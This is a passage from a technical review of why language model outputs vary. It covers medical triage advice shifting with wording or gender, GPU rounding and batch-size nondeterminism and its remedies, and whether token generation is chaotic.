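| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but even capital letters changed the advice more often than chance alone. Recommendations about visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points on average. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so an accuracy score would not have shown that more patients were wrongly told to stay at home.

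Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the test at temperature zero, but the results are hard to use. They assumed that unaltered messages would produce no changes, yet their table lists a 24% change for those messages.

With most edits, the models also changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly advised women against a visit. With extra spaces, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women.

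Something other than the patient's stated gender may cause these gaps. The researchers removed gender from the text, asked each model to guess it, and found similar gaps between the patients it took for women and those it took for men. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed was a woman, so its guesses may have depended on how serious a case looked. If so, the two groups would contain different kinds of illness.

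*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same team, separates the effect of the case from the effect of the gender label more directly. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was 8.5 points less accurate about visits for female patients than for male ones. When the researchers swapped the genders, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that were originally women's, so most of the gap came from the cases. For the other models, most differences between the sexes were not significant.

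### When a different answer is justified

*Sense and Sensitivity* includes a message from a cancer patient who has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The patient asks whether this is a side effect of treatment or a sign of something else. The rewritten message adds only two words, so that the patient has "some" difficulty swallowing and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect.

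| Message | Physicians' majority | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B and Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | see a clinician, and arrange a test or referral | see a clinician, and arrange a test or referral |
| With "some" and "likely" | see a clinician, and arrange a test or referral | neither |

The study treats the physicians' recommendation as correct. The patient still reports a week of pain when swallowing, although "some difficulty" might suggest a milder symptom. A doctor learns nothing about the cause from the added "likely."

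Whether such a change is an error depends on how much the new wording should alter the estimated risk and how close that estimate already was to the threshold for changing the advice. Suppose a doctor recommends a visit whenever the chance of a serious cause is above 5%. If the patient's hedging reasonably lowers the estimate from 5.5% to 4.5%, a different recommendation is justified, but a drop from 40% to 35% should not change the recommendation.

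Extra spaces, capital letters and most typos (but not those in a dose or drug name) should not change the estimate. When such an edit changes the advice more often than resampling does, the model is sensitive to something irrelevant, whichever recommendation is right.

Gender is less clear, because removing it takes away information that a doctor might use. The MIT-led team excluded cases that involved pregnancy, reproductive organs or similar conditions, but many of the remaining illnesses are more common in one sex than the other.

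Changing a message's tone can also change the facts it conveys. In another message from *Sense and Sensitivity*, a patient with stomach pain had eaten something "somewhat spicy" for lunch. The uncertain version changed this to "possibly spicy", which makes the patient seem less sure of a harmless explanation. All five models went from recommending no test or referral to recommending one, though most of the physicians still saw no need. In the earlier case, hedging had instead led the models to recommend less care.

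Some experiments deliberately add medical information. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added a patient's account that contradicted objective findings. GPT-5 changed nine answers as a result, and three other leading models stayed correct in five of those cases. The error here was giving more weight to the patient's account than to better evidence. A changed answer is not automatically wrong, because a doctor should take a contradiction seriously.

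### Comparison with doctors

A model's change in recommendation may be reasonable if doctors also change theirs when the message changes. For *Sense and Sensitivity*, ten physicians reviewed original and edited cases. Three physicians read each version, and none read two versions of the same case. The majority view on the original counted as correct.

The majority answer among physicians changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. Some edits may have altered the medical situation, but different physicians read the two versions, so ordinary disagreement could also explain the changes. Having a second group of physicians read the unedited cases would have shown how much the majority answer changes through disagreement alone, just as repeated runs on the same prompt show how much a model's answers vary without any edit.

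The researchers then left out every case in which the majority had changed. The table shows how much accuracy changed on the remaining cases, in percentage points, averaged over the three recommendations. Each model's answer is the majority vote from three runs.

| | Accuracy on all original cases | Gender edits | Tone edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −1.8 | −5.4 |
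| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −15.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.0 | −4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.9 | −13.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.1 | +0.5 |

These figures are good evidence that models change their advice when doctors see no reason to. They don't show that doctors are more consistent than models, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' advice was stable. Across all the Reddit posts, colourful language lowered the physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points for both Llama-3.3-70B and MedGemma, 10.1 for GPT-4o, 12.0 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 14.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' drop is probably an overestimate, since their own votes helped define the correct answers for the original posts.

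MedGemma was the steadiest model overall but also the least accurate. Always giving the more common answer to each question would score about 84%, ten points more than MedGemma, and the answers would never change with the wording.

Physicians agreed with each other 96% of the time on the unedited exam-style cases, but only 86% on the Reddit posts. Agreement was much lower in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), where the human readers were 36 medical students. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.84 for the physicians on unedited cases. The two studies used different mixtures of cases, but a standard based on a few inexperienced readers is clearly weak.

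*The MedPerturb Dataset* also concludes that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style. Part of the evidence is mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other. This is misleading when a model nearly always gives the same recommendation, as these models often did. If a model advises every patient against managing at home, its answers never change, but its mutual information is zero, as it would be if it answered at random. The human readers did change their recommendations when GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation or a summary, choosing fewer tests and more care at home. Such rewriting can leave out or play down clinical details, so the new recommendations may have been reasonable.

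### Consultations over several turns

How a patient speaks also affects which facts the doctor learns in a consultation. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records. The language model DeepSeek-Chat played the patient, answering from the record, and 15 models, including DeepSeek-Chat, took turns as the doctor. GPT-4o diagnosed 67.5% of cases correctly when it saw the full record and 31.6% when it had to ask questions. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 41.9% for Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate model, and by between 13 and 39 percentage points across all the models.

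The models diagnosed from less evidence because their questions covered only 10% to 37% of the available information, so most of this drop is not sensitivity to wording. The researchers examined 943 wrong diagnoses. In 30% of them, the model failed to ask a decisive question, and in 40% it hedged when it had enough information to commit to a diagnosis.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave the same case to simulated patients with different levels of education, fluency and emotion. Accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for the least educated patients than for the most educated, and broken English also lowered it. Emotional tone had a modest effect. In one heart failure case, the less educated patient talked about eating too much salt, while the more educated one mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, so the model received different evidence about the same illness. It may have been right to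 consider different diagnoses at first, but it should have asked about the missing symptoms.

Three resident physicians outscored five models on 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patients, averaging 48% to the models' 27%, and they needed fewer questions.

A patient can also pressure a model into abandoning a correct answer. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and Eiras, 2025) challenged models' answers to medical exam questions in later turns, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to as low as 13.5%. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used follow-up questions from real patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 to 59.0 by the third question. Later questions may be harder, so that drop can't be attributed to changes in wording.

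The exam studies show that a model can score high with one wording and worse with another. They can't show how often a changed answer would harm a patient, because a doctor might catch the mistake, or the patient might ask again or ignore the advice. The triage tests come closer to measuring this, but language models wrote many of the edits, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody followed the patients afterwards.

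Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues that tested models with real users. Working alone, models identified the condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The trial didn't compare different wordings, so it is still unknown how much of the gap comes from the way people describe their symptoms.

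## The same prompt run on different hardware

Akimitsu's repeated runs showed that the same prompt often produces different text even with greedy decoding, which should always produce the same text. A company may update its model between two runs, but the text can also change when the model, the prompt and the software all stay the same. Computers round numbers when they add them, and the rounded result depends on the order of addition.

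### How the order of additions changes a sum

A language model computes each logit by multiplying thousands of pairs of numbers and adding up the products. The computer has a fixed number of bits for each number, so it has to round. Three formats are common:

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the fraction | Distance between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 |
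| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 |

BF16 is commonly used to run language models because it takes half the memory of FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its rounding with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, which is exactly 1.0043. BF16 has no numbers between 1 and 1.0078, so a value between them rounds up only if it is above their midpoint, 1.0039.

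- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is above the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though other sums can still differ in the last digit.

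A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, works on them at the same time and then combines the results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of combining varies with the timing of these parallel calculations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, so timing isn't the usual cause. Results vary because of changes in the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size, so a request can get slightly different logits when the server is busy. Users can't see or control how busy it is.

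The type of GPU matters for a similar reason. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied a typical rule for splitting sums to the same calculation on three NVIDIA GPUs. The rule split the sum into 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100.

These effects can appear and disappear unexpectedly. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on single texts and then on batches of eight. Batching changed the gap between the top two logits at 53.5% of positions in 384-token texts, but at none in 512-token texts. Someone who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batch size had no effect.

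### Twelve hardware configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences change benchmark scores. They ran four open models with greedy decoding in each number format, using 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, write long chains of thought, and the other two write much shorter solutions.

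The table shows standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. For length, it shows the average of the 30 problems' standard deviations.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Length in BF16 (tokens) | Length in FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
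| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of 9.15 points is about 2.7 of the 30 questions. Yuan and colleagues summarise this as up to 9% variation in accuracy, which understates the spread, because a standard deviation that large is possible only if the best and worst configurations differ by at least six questions.

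On average, this model was no less accurate in BF16 than in FP32. Across the six configurations with A100 GPUs, it solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, with an average of 13.7, and always 13 in FP32. The constant FP32 score is still an imprecise measure of the model's ability, because with only 30 questions, a score of 13 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, however often the run is repeated.

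The small number of questions also explains much of the instability in the BF16 scores, since each AIME question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models, even though the generated text differed between configurations on 78% to 100% of the problems.

Averaging over many sampled solutions also makes the score more stable. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each AIME problem, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied across six configurations with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. The number format no longer made a clear difference. They recommend averaging several sampled runs when computing power allows, and using FP32 for a single greedy run.

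### Near-ties and the divergence point

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two BF16 runs produced the same text until one wrote "know" and the other wrote "have".

| | Probability of "know" | Probability of "have" | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 49.75% | 43.91% | know |
| Second run | 46.64% | 46.65% | have |

The runs diverge here. The lead in the first run is almost six percentage points, but the logits differ by only ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits are in that range, moving one by a single rounding step would remove the lead.

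Even a harmless first difference can lead to others. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses were identical for 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight. Both are correct, but after 1,000 tokens there were 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

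Whether a token changes depends on the gap between the top two logits:

g = z₁ − z₂

The second token overtakes the first if a change of hardware shifts their relative scores by more than the gap g in the second token's favour. Cooper and colleagues measured this gap at 2.6 million tokens written by three open models. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1 and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. In BF16, switching to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063, enough to change the token only at a near-tie. Consistent with this, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the top token 62 times in 32,640 predictions by Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, always where the gap was below 0.05.

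Near-ties are rare, but a long text is likely to contain some. If each token has the same small probability p of changing, the probability of at least one change in L tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^L

The measurements by Cooper and colleagues imply that p is very roughly 0.3% in BF16, so the chance of a change is 26% in 100 tokens and 95% in 1,000. They used this formula to predict what share of problems would give different texts, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is fairly close for such a simple model.

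Long reasoning also leaves more text in which a difference can grow. On AIME in BF16, outputs first differed after an average of 46 and 67 tokens in the two reasoning models, and 82 and 22 in the other two. The reasoning models didn't consistently diverge earlier, but they wrote thousands more tokens afterwards, so they had more chances to choose another method or go back over a step.

### The same GPU with a different number format

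Changing only the number format can have the same effect as changing the hardware. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU, mainly in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, so the format caused these differences.

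To find out why some prompts diverged, Du and colleagues traced rounding differences through TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 GSM8K problems. The outputs diverged on 59 of them. On average, the hidden states in the model's last layer differed slightly less between formats for these problems than for the other 41. But the top two logits were much closer together. They were exactly equal in BF16 in 30 of the 59 cases, while the median gap for the other 41 was about 5.9.

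A small gap between the top two tokens is almost inevitable at the point of divergence, because a small shift can't reverse a large lead. The hidden states are more informative. If rounding errors grew out of control on some prompts and faded on others, the hidden states should have shown larger errors on the prompts that diverged, but they didn't. For this model at least, divergence depended mainly on whether an ordinary rounding error occurred where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

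Switching formats changes a model's text far more often than it changes whether the answer is right. On the HumanEval programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the same text in BF16 and FP16 only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same pass or fail result 97.6% of the time. Its GSM8K answers were less stable. Of 100 problems, it got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, although its overall accuracy barely changed, from 27% to 28%. Those scores are low partly because the prompts left out the model's usual chat format. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tested with its own chat format, scored 66%, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Comparing two models isn't enough to tell whether this difference in stability comes from accuracy, the prompt format or something else.

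### Stable, chaotic and signal-dominated regimes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, a paper from April, describe the growth of rounding errors inside a model as chaotic. They made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32. Islam and colleagues found three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

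- In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays exactly the same.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors grow through the layers and outweigh it. The size of the effect then hardly depends on which direction the embeddings moved in.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and some directions have much more effect than others, as the model's equations predict.

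In FP32, a change of 10⁻¹⁰ could fall in the chaotic regime, while a change of 0.1 was signal-dominated. Using more bits moved the boundaries towards smaller changes, but the pattern remained.

Their measure of sensitivity divides the movement of the hidden state by the size of the change:

D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

Here x is the original embedding, v the direction of the change, ε its size and f(x) the final hidden state. Some values of D exceed a million, but partly because ε is so small. If a change of 10⁻¹⁰ moves the hidden state by 10⁻⁴, D is a million, even though 10⁻⁴ is a very small movement.

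Islam and colleagues also tested whether such movements could change the next token. Starting from the prompt "The capital of France is", they adjusted the embedding until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then varied it by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions at once and recorded the top token at each point on a grid. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring cells had different top tokens, and the grid contained about 800 separate regions. The boundary between the two tokens is very irregular at this scale, but not completely random, because picking each cell's token with even odds would make about half of the neighbours differ.

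This result applies only to a near-tie that Islam and colleagues constructed, and they say the top token should normally have a clear lead on this prompt. On ordinary prompts, the average gap between the top two logits was between 0.54 and 0.98, while the final hidden state moved by at most 0.015. Comparing these directly could mislead because they are on different scales, but the gaps themselves hardly changed. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the smallest gap equaled the average to four decimal places. In the fourth, the average was 0.535 and the smallest 0.504. The changes were therefore far too small to reverse the order of the top two tokens.

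The experiment is good evidence that rounding makes a model's response irregular at very small scales. It doesn't show that the model's word choice or reasoning is usually chaotic, because each test covered only the next token. In a long text, the irregularity matters at the occasional point where two candidate tokens are almost equally likely.

### Remedies and their costs

One approach is to compute in FP32, which makes the rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues also developed LayerCast, a version that uses less memory by storing most of the model's parameters in BF16 and converting each layer's to FP32 just before using them. The GPU still has to read the parameters in their larger form, so LayerCast does little for speed.

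Higher precision makes changes rarer, but only exact agreement prevents them all. Cooper and colleagues found that, for small gaps, the share of tokens at risk was roughly proportional to the rounding error. Making the error ten times smaller therefore prevents about nine in ten of the changes.

Fixing the order of the additions removes the cause of these differences. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that do a model's calculations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method within a month. These batch-invariant kernels make runs on one type of GPU match, but another type may still add in a different order. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse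 to fix the order across GPU types too, by doing the main calculations in FP32 with the same instructions on every GPU.

Two other methods address the near-ties. Du and colleagues recalculated the final logits in FP32 only when the top two were less than 0.001 apart. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to leave a wider gap between the top two tokens, whichever token ranked first.

The results below come from different models and tests, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

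| Remedy | Outputs that differed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | 2–9% of MATH500 problems, down from 78–100% in BF16 | about twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | 0–0.51% of problems across three GPU types, down from 31–100% | 34% less memory than FP32, but much slower than BF16 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | none of the 1,000 texts about Feynman | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short outputs |
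| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% of problems across three GPU types | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| FP32 at near-ties only | 37% of GSM8K problems, down from 59% | under 4% more time, but no benefit in batches of 8 or more |
| Training for wider gaps | 38.1% of GSM8K problems, down from 53.8% | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

The best choice depends on why someone needs repeatable output. An auditor who has to reproduce a model's exact text on another type of GPU needs both machines to do the arithmetic in the same fixed order. A researcher comparing two models can often skip these remedies and average over more questions and more sampled answers.

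### Why repeatable output can still depend on wording

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same sequence of tokens. A reworded prompt is a different sequence, so it can lead to a different output, and that output will be just as repeatable. Model B in the first section behaves this way.

Cooper and colleagues accidentally changed the prompt during some of their tests of Llama-3.2-3B. The model's standard template inserts the current date, and some runs continued past midnight. The new date produced different texts for up to 37.6% of problems that would otherwise have matched on every GPU. This happened with and without their remedy, so they kept the date constant in all the results they reported.

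More precise arithmetic doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording, because a change of wording would shift the logits even without rounding errors. When Jiang and colleagues deleted an uninformative "and", the gap between the top two words moved by about 0.52. That is roughly eight times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types in BF16, and tens of thousands of times the shift under LayerCast.

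Repeatable output makes sensitivity to wording easier to measure, because it rules out chance without extra runs. But the experimenter still needs several wordings, because a change between one pair could be typical of the model or could occur only because the model's top answers to that question were nearly tied.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic output is harmful because a single repeatable answer hides how uncertain the model is. They report that models which seemed perfectly reliable on one standard prompt often failed when it was paraphrased. This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, but a weaker one against repeatable arithmetic. Batch-invariant kernels work with sampling as well as greedy decoding, so a tester can still draw many answers at a higher temperature, and the kernels keep server load from affecting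 them.

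## Tiny changes to the internal representation of a prompt

Any edit to a prompt's text changes at least one whole token. Researchers can make much smaller changes by editing the prompt's embeddings, the numbers that enter the model's first layer. They can then test whether two almost identical starting points lead to texts that diverge, as two almost identical weather patterns do. Weather is chaotic in the mathematical sense, and some researchers describe language models' reasoning as chaotic too.

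### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, without any randomness. It stays within limits, never settles into a repeating cycle, and moves nearby starting points apart at an exponential rate:

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^(λt)

Here δ(0) is the distance between two starting points, δ(t) is the distance after t steps, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that small differences grow, and a negative one means that they shrink. Solving for the time when the distance reaches 1 gives

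t = ln(1 / δ(0)) / λ

If λ is 0.1 per token, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 after ln(10,000) / 0.1, or about 92 tokens. A starting difference ten times smaller takes only about 23 more tokens to reach 1. For the same reason, more precise measurements extend a weather forecast by very little.

One of the simplest chaotic systems takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part and repeats. Two numbers that start 0.0001 apart are 0.0002 apart after one step and about 0.1 apart after ten, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. Doubling stretches the difference, and dropping the whole-number part folds the numbers back into their range. Chaos requires both, because stretching alone would make the numbers grow without limit.

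Strictly, the exponent is a limit, in which the initial difference shrinks to zero and the number of steps grows without end:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ(0)→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t) / δ(0))

Real texts end, so researchers estimate the exponent over a finite number of steps. They must also define a step. In this section, a step is one generated token or one pass around a feedback loop. The quasi-Lyapunov exponent in the next section instead measures growth from layer to layer.

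### Two runs from almost the same prompt

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on open-ended prompts, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel. The model represents each token by 1,536 numbers, and the researchers added small random changes to these numbers. The changes had a total norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) between 0.00025 and 0.0005. A change with a norm of 0.0004, spread evenly across a 60-token prompt, would alter each of the prompt's 92,160 numbers by just over a millionth.

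They then used greedy decoding to generate text from slightly different versions of the same prompt, and compared the model's hidden states in two runs at each token. Their main measure was cosine distance, which is zero when the two hidden-state vectors point in the same direction.

In about 90% of the pairs, the two texts stayed identical for a while. Their hidden states differed slightly, but the difference could shrink, which gives a negative exponent for that part of the text. Then the two runs chose different tokens, and the difference rose sharply and soon levelled off. The remaining pairs followed less regular patterns.

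The choice of token explains much of this shape. As long as both runs choose the same token, the next step starts from the same embedding, and any difference in the final hidden state is lost. The runs then differ only in what the model has stored about earlier tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can be enough to change which one the model chooses.

Jaca and colleagues also used a separate model to turn each sentence of the output into a list of numbers. By this measure, the texts seemed to diverge more gradually. But each list combines information from many tokens, which smooths out sudden changes, so this result is not evidence that the difference grows gradually inside the model.

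### What each part of the model does to a difference

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. A normalization step precedes each block, and a residual connection adds the block's input to its output. Jaca and colleagues measured how much each part can amplify a small difference. They used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly.

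**Attention** gives each token a weighted average of values from itself and earlier tokens. If A stands for the weights and V for the values, a small difference δ has two effects:

δ(AV) ≈ (δA)V + A(δV)

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two earlier tokens with values of 2 and 10, for an average of 4.4. If the first value rises by 0.1, the average rises by 0.07. If the weights shift to 0.69 and 0.31 instead, the average rises by 0.08. Averaging can't enlarge a change in the tokens' values, but a slight shift in the weights can have a large effect when those values are far apart.

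Attention could stretch differences in every layer, and the maximum stretch grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Some of this growth may come from copying. If N tokens all attend to one altered token, they each receive the same difference, and the combined norm of N equal differences is √N times the norm of a single difference.

**The feed-forward block** processes each token separately. It too could enlarge some differences in every layer, and in all but the first few layers it enlarged randomly chosen differences on average.

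**Normalization** divides a hidden state by the typical size of its numbers (their root mean square). For a hidden state of two numbers, 3 and 4, this is 3.54. Adding 0.03 and 0.04 makes the state longer without changing its direction, and normalization removes that difference. Adding 0.04 and −0.03 changes the direction, and normalization keeps this difference but reduces its norm from 0.05 to 0.014. Jaca and colleagues compare this to the folding in a chaotic system. When the typical size is below 1, however, the division enlarges a difference that changes the direction.

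**The residual connection** adds a block's input to its output, so a difference in the input continues through the model even if normalization removed it from the values the block processed. A difference of 0.05 becomes 0.07 if the block adds 0.02 in the same direction, and 0.03 if it adds the same amount in the opposite direction.

Together, these parts made a small difference grow quickly in the first few layers, hold steady through the middle and shrink in the last layers. Doubling the initial difference almost exactly doubled its size in the middle layers. In Liu and Chu's experiment, by contrast, the hidden states of the reworded prompts were furthest apart in the last layer, but those prompts contained different tokens from the start.

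Jaca and colleagues found the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini. This behaviour occurs within a single pass through the layers, so it is not enough to show that text generation is chaotic, because choosing a token at the end of each pass can discard any remaining difference.

### Limiting how far back the model can see

Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. To see how attention carries a difference, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, including itself. They used an initial change of norm 0.0001 and recorded when the two texts first differed.

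| Attention window | When the texts differed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | never | no information passes between tokens |
| Very small | almost at once | the altered tokens dominate what the model sees |
| Intermediate | never | identical new tokens replace the altered prompt |
| Large | after a delay | the altered prompt stays in view |

With an intermediate window, the model at first has enough context to choose the same tokens in both runs. Those tokens gradually push the altered prompt out of the window, but their hidden states still carry a trace of it, which can pass to later tokens. In a model with 28 layers and a window of w tokens, the trace can reach at most 28(w − 1) tokens past the prompt. With a window of 10, the calculation would no longer depend on the altered prompt after 252 identical tokens, and the two runs would match exactly from then on.

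With intermediate windows, the difference died out once the model could no longer read the altered embeddings. A difference that grew by itself from token to token would not need the prompt to remain readable. This suggests a weaker conclusion than that of Jaca and colleagues, who conclude that chaotic growth occurs through attention.

Rounding may also have affected these experiments. The model ran in FP16, and Jaca and colleagues put the rounding error at about 0.0005 for typical hidden states. The changes in the main experiment were no larger than that, and the change in the window experiment was a fifth of that size. This comparison is rough because FP16 represents smaller numbers more precisely, and embeddings may contain many small numbers. Jaca and colleagues also report that the response was still proportional to the size of the change at the sizes used in the main experiment, which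 rounding noise alone would not produce.

Islam and colleagues tested a way to separate a model's own sensitivity to small changes from the effect of rounding errors. On one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B appeared to amplify a tiny change by a factor of more than 900, although the maximum possible under its equations is about 615. They then added slight random noise to the embeddings, which made the rounding errors vary from run to run, and averaged over 100 runs so that the errors largely cancelled out. The estimate settled near 600. The same check would show how much of the hidden-state difference in the DeepSeek model comes from the altered prompt.

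### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Jaca and colleagues believe the model operates near the edge of chaos. Its hidden states stay within limits, but a tiny change to the prompt can produce completely different text. They also found patterns like those of known chaotic systems in recurrence plots, which put a dot at every pair of moments when a system is in nearly the same state.

A repeating cycle produces long diagonal lines in such a plot, because if two moments match, the moments after them also match. Random noise produces scattered dots. Chaotic systems typically produce many short diagonals, because similar stretches resemble each other for a while and then diverge. The plots for the last layer of the DeepSeek model contained short diagonals of many lengths, while those for the first layer looked more like noise.

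This is suggestive, but ordinary writing might produce similar plots. Jaca and colleagues traced some regular stripes to lists in the output, and found that jumps between blocks of similar states often coincided with a change of subject. People also write lists and change the subject. A recurrence plot of the same model reading a magazine article would show whether the short diagonals are related to how the model generates text.

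The way the texts separate is harder to reconcile with chaos. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per token, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 0.00027 after 10 tokens and 0.00074 after 20. In the experiment, the difference stayed small or shrank and then jumped, so exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly. Such data can still yield a positive exponent. Suppose the distance is 0.001 for 80 tokens and 0.4 at the next one. The average growth rate is ln(400) / 81, or 0.074 per token, even though the distance didn't grow before the jump. Jaca and colleagues accept that they can't estimate the exponent reliably, and suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

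Experimenters could use that measure to help settle the question by varying the size of the initial change. If the difference grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, each tenfold reduction in the initial change will delay the split by about 23 tokens. If the difference instead stays about the same size until it meets a near-tie, a change ten times smaller will reverse about a tenth as many near-ties, so the split will take about ten times as long on average. Cooper and colleagues found roughly this proportional pattern for rounding errors, which favours the second explanation.

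The formal definition also fits poorly. If a text has a fixed length and there are no exact ties between candidate tokens, a small enough change to the embeddings alters no tokens, so the model is sensitive only to changes above a certain size. The text is also finite, and Farid points out that the model never returns to an earlier state because the context keeps growing. The results on diverging texts come mainly from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, although the window experiment gave similar results in a second model.

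Physicists call irregular behaviour with a negative Lyapunov exponent "stable chaos". *Dynamical formation of stable irregular transients in discontinuous map systems* (2009) describes it as a long irregular phase that usually occurs in systems whose rules contain sudden jumps. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each have a few possible states, can behave similarly. *Chaos in a simple cellular automata model of a uniform society* describes such a system as "insensitive of infinitesimal perturbations" but says it reacts unpredictably to finite ones.

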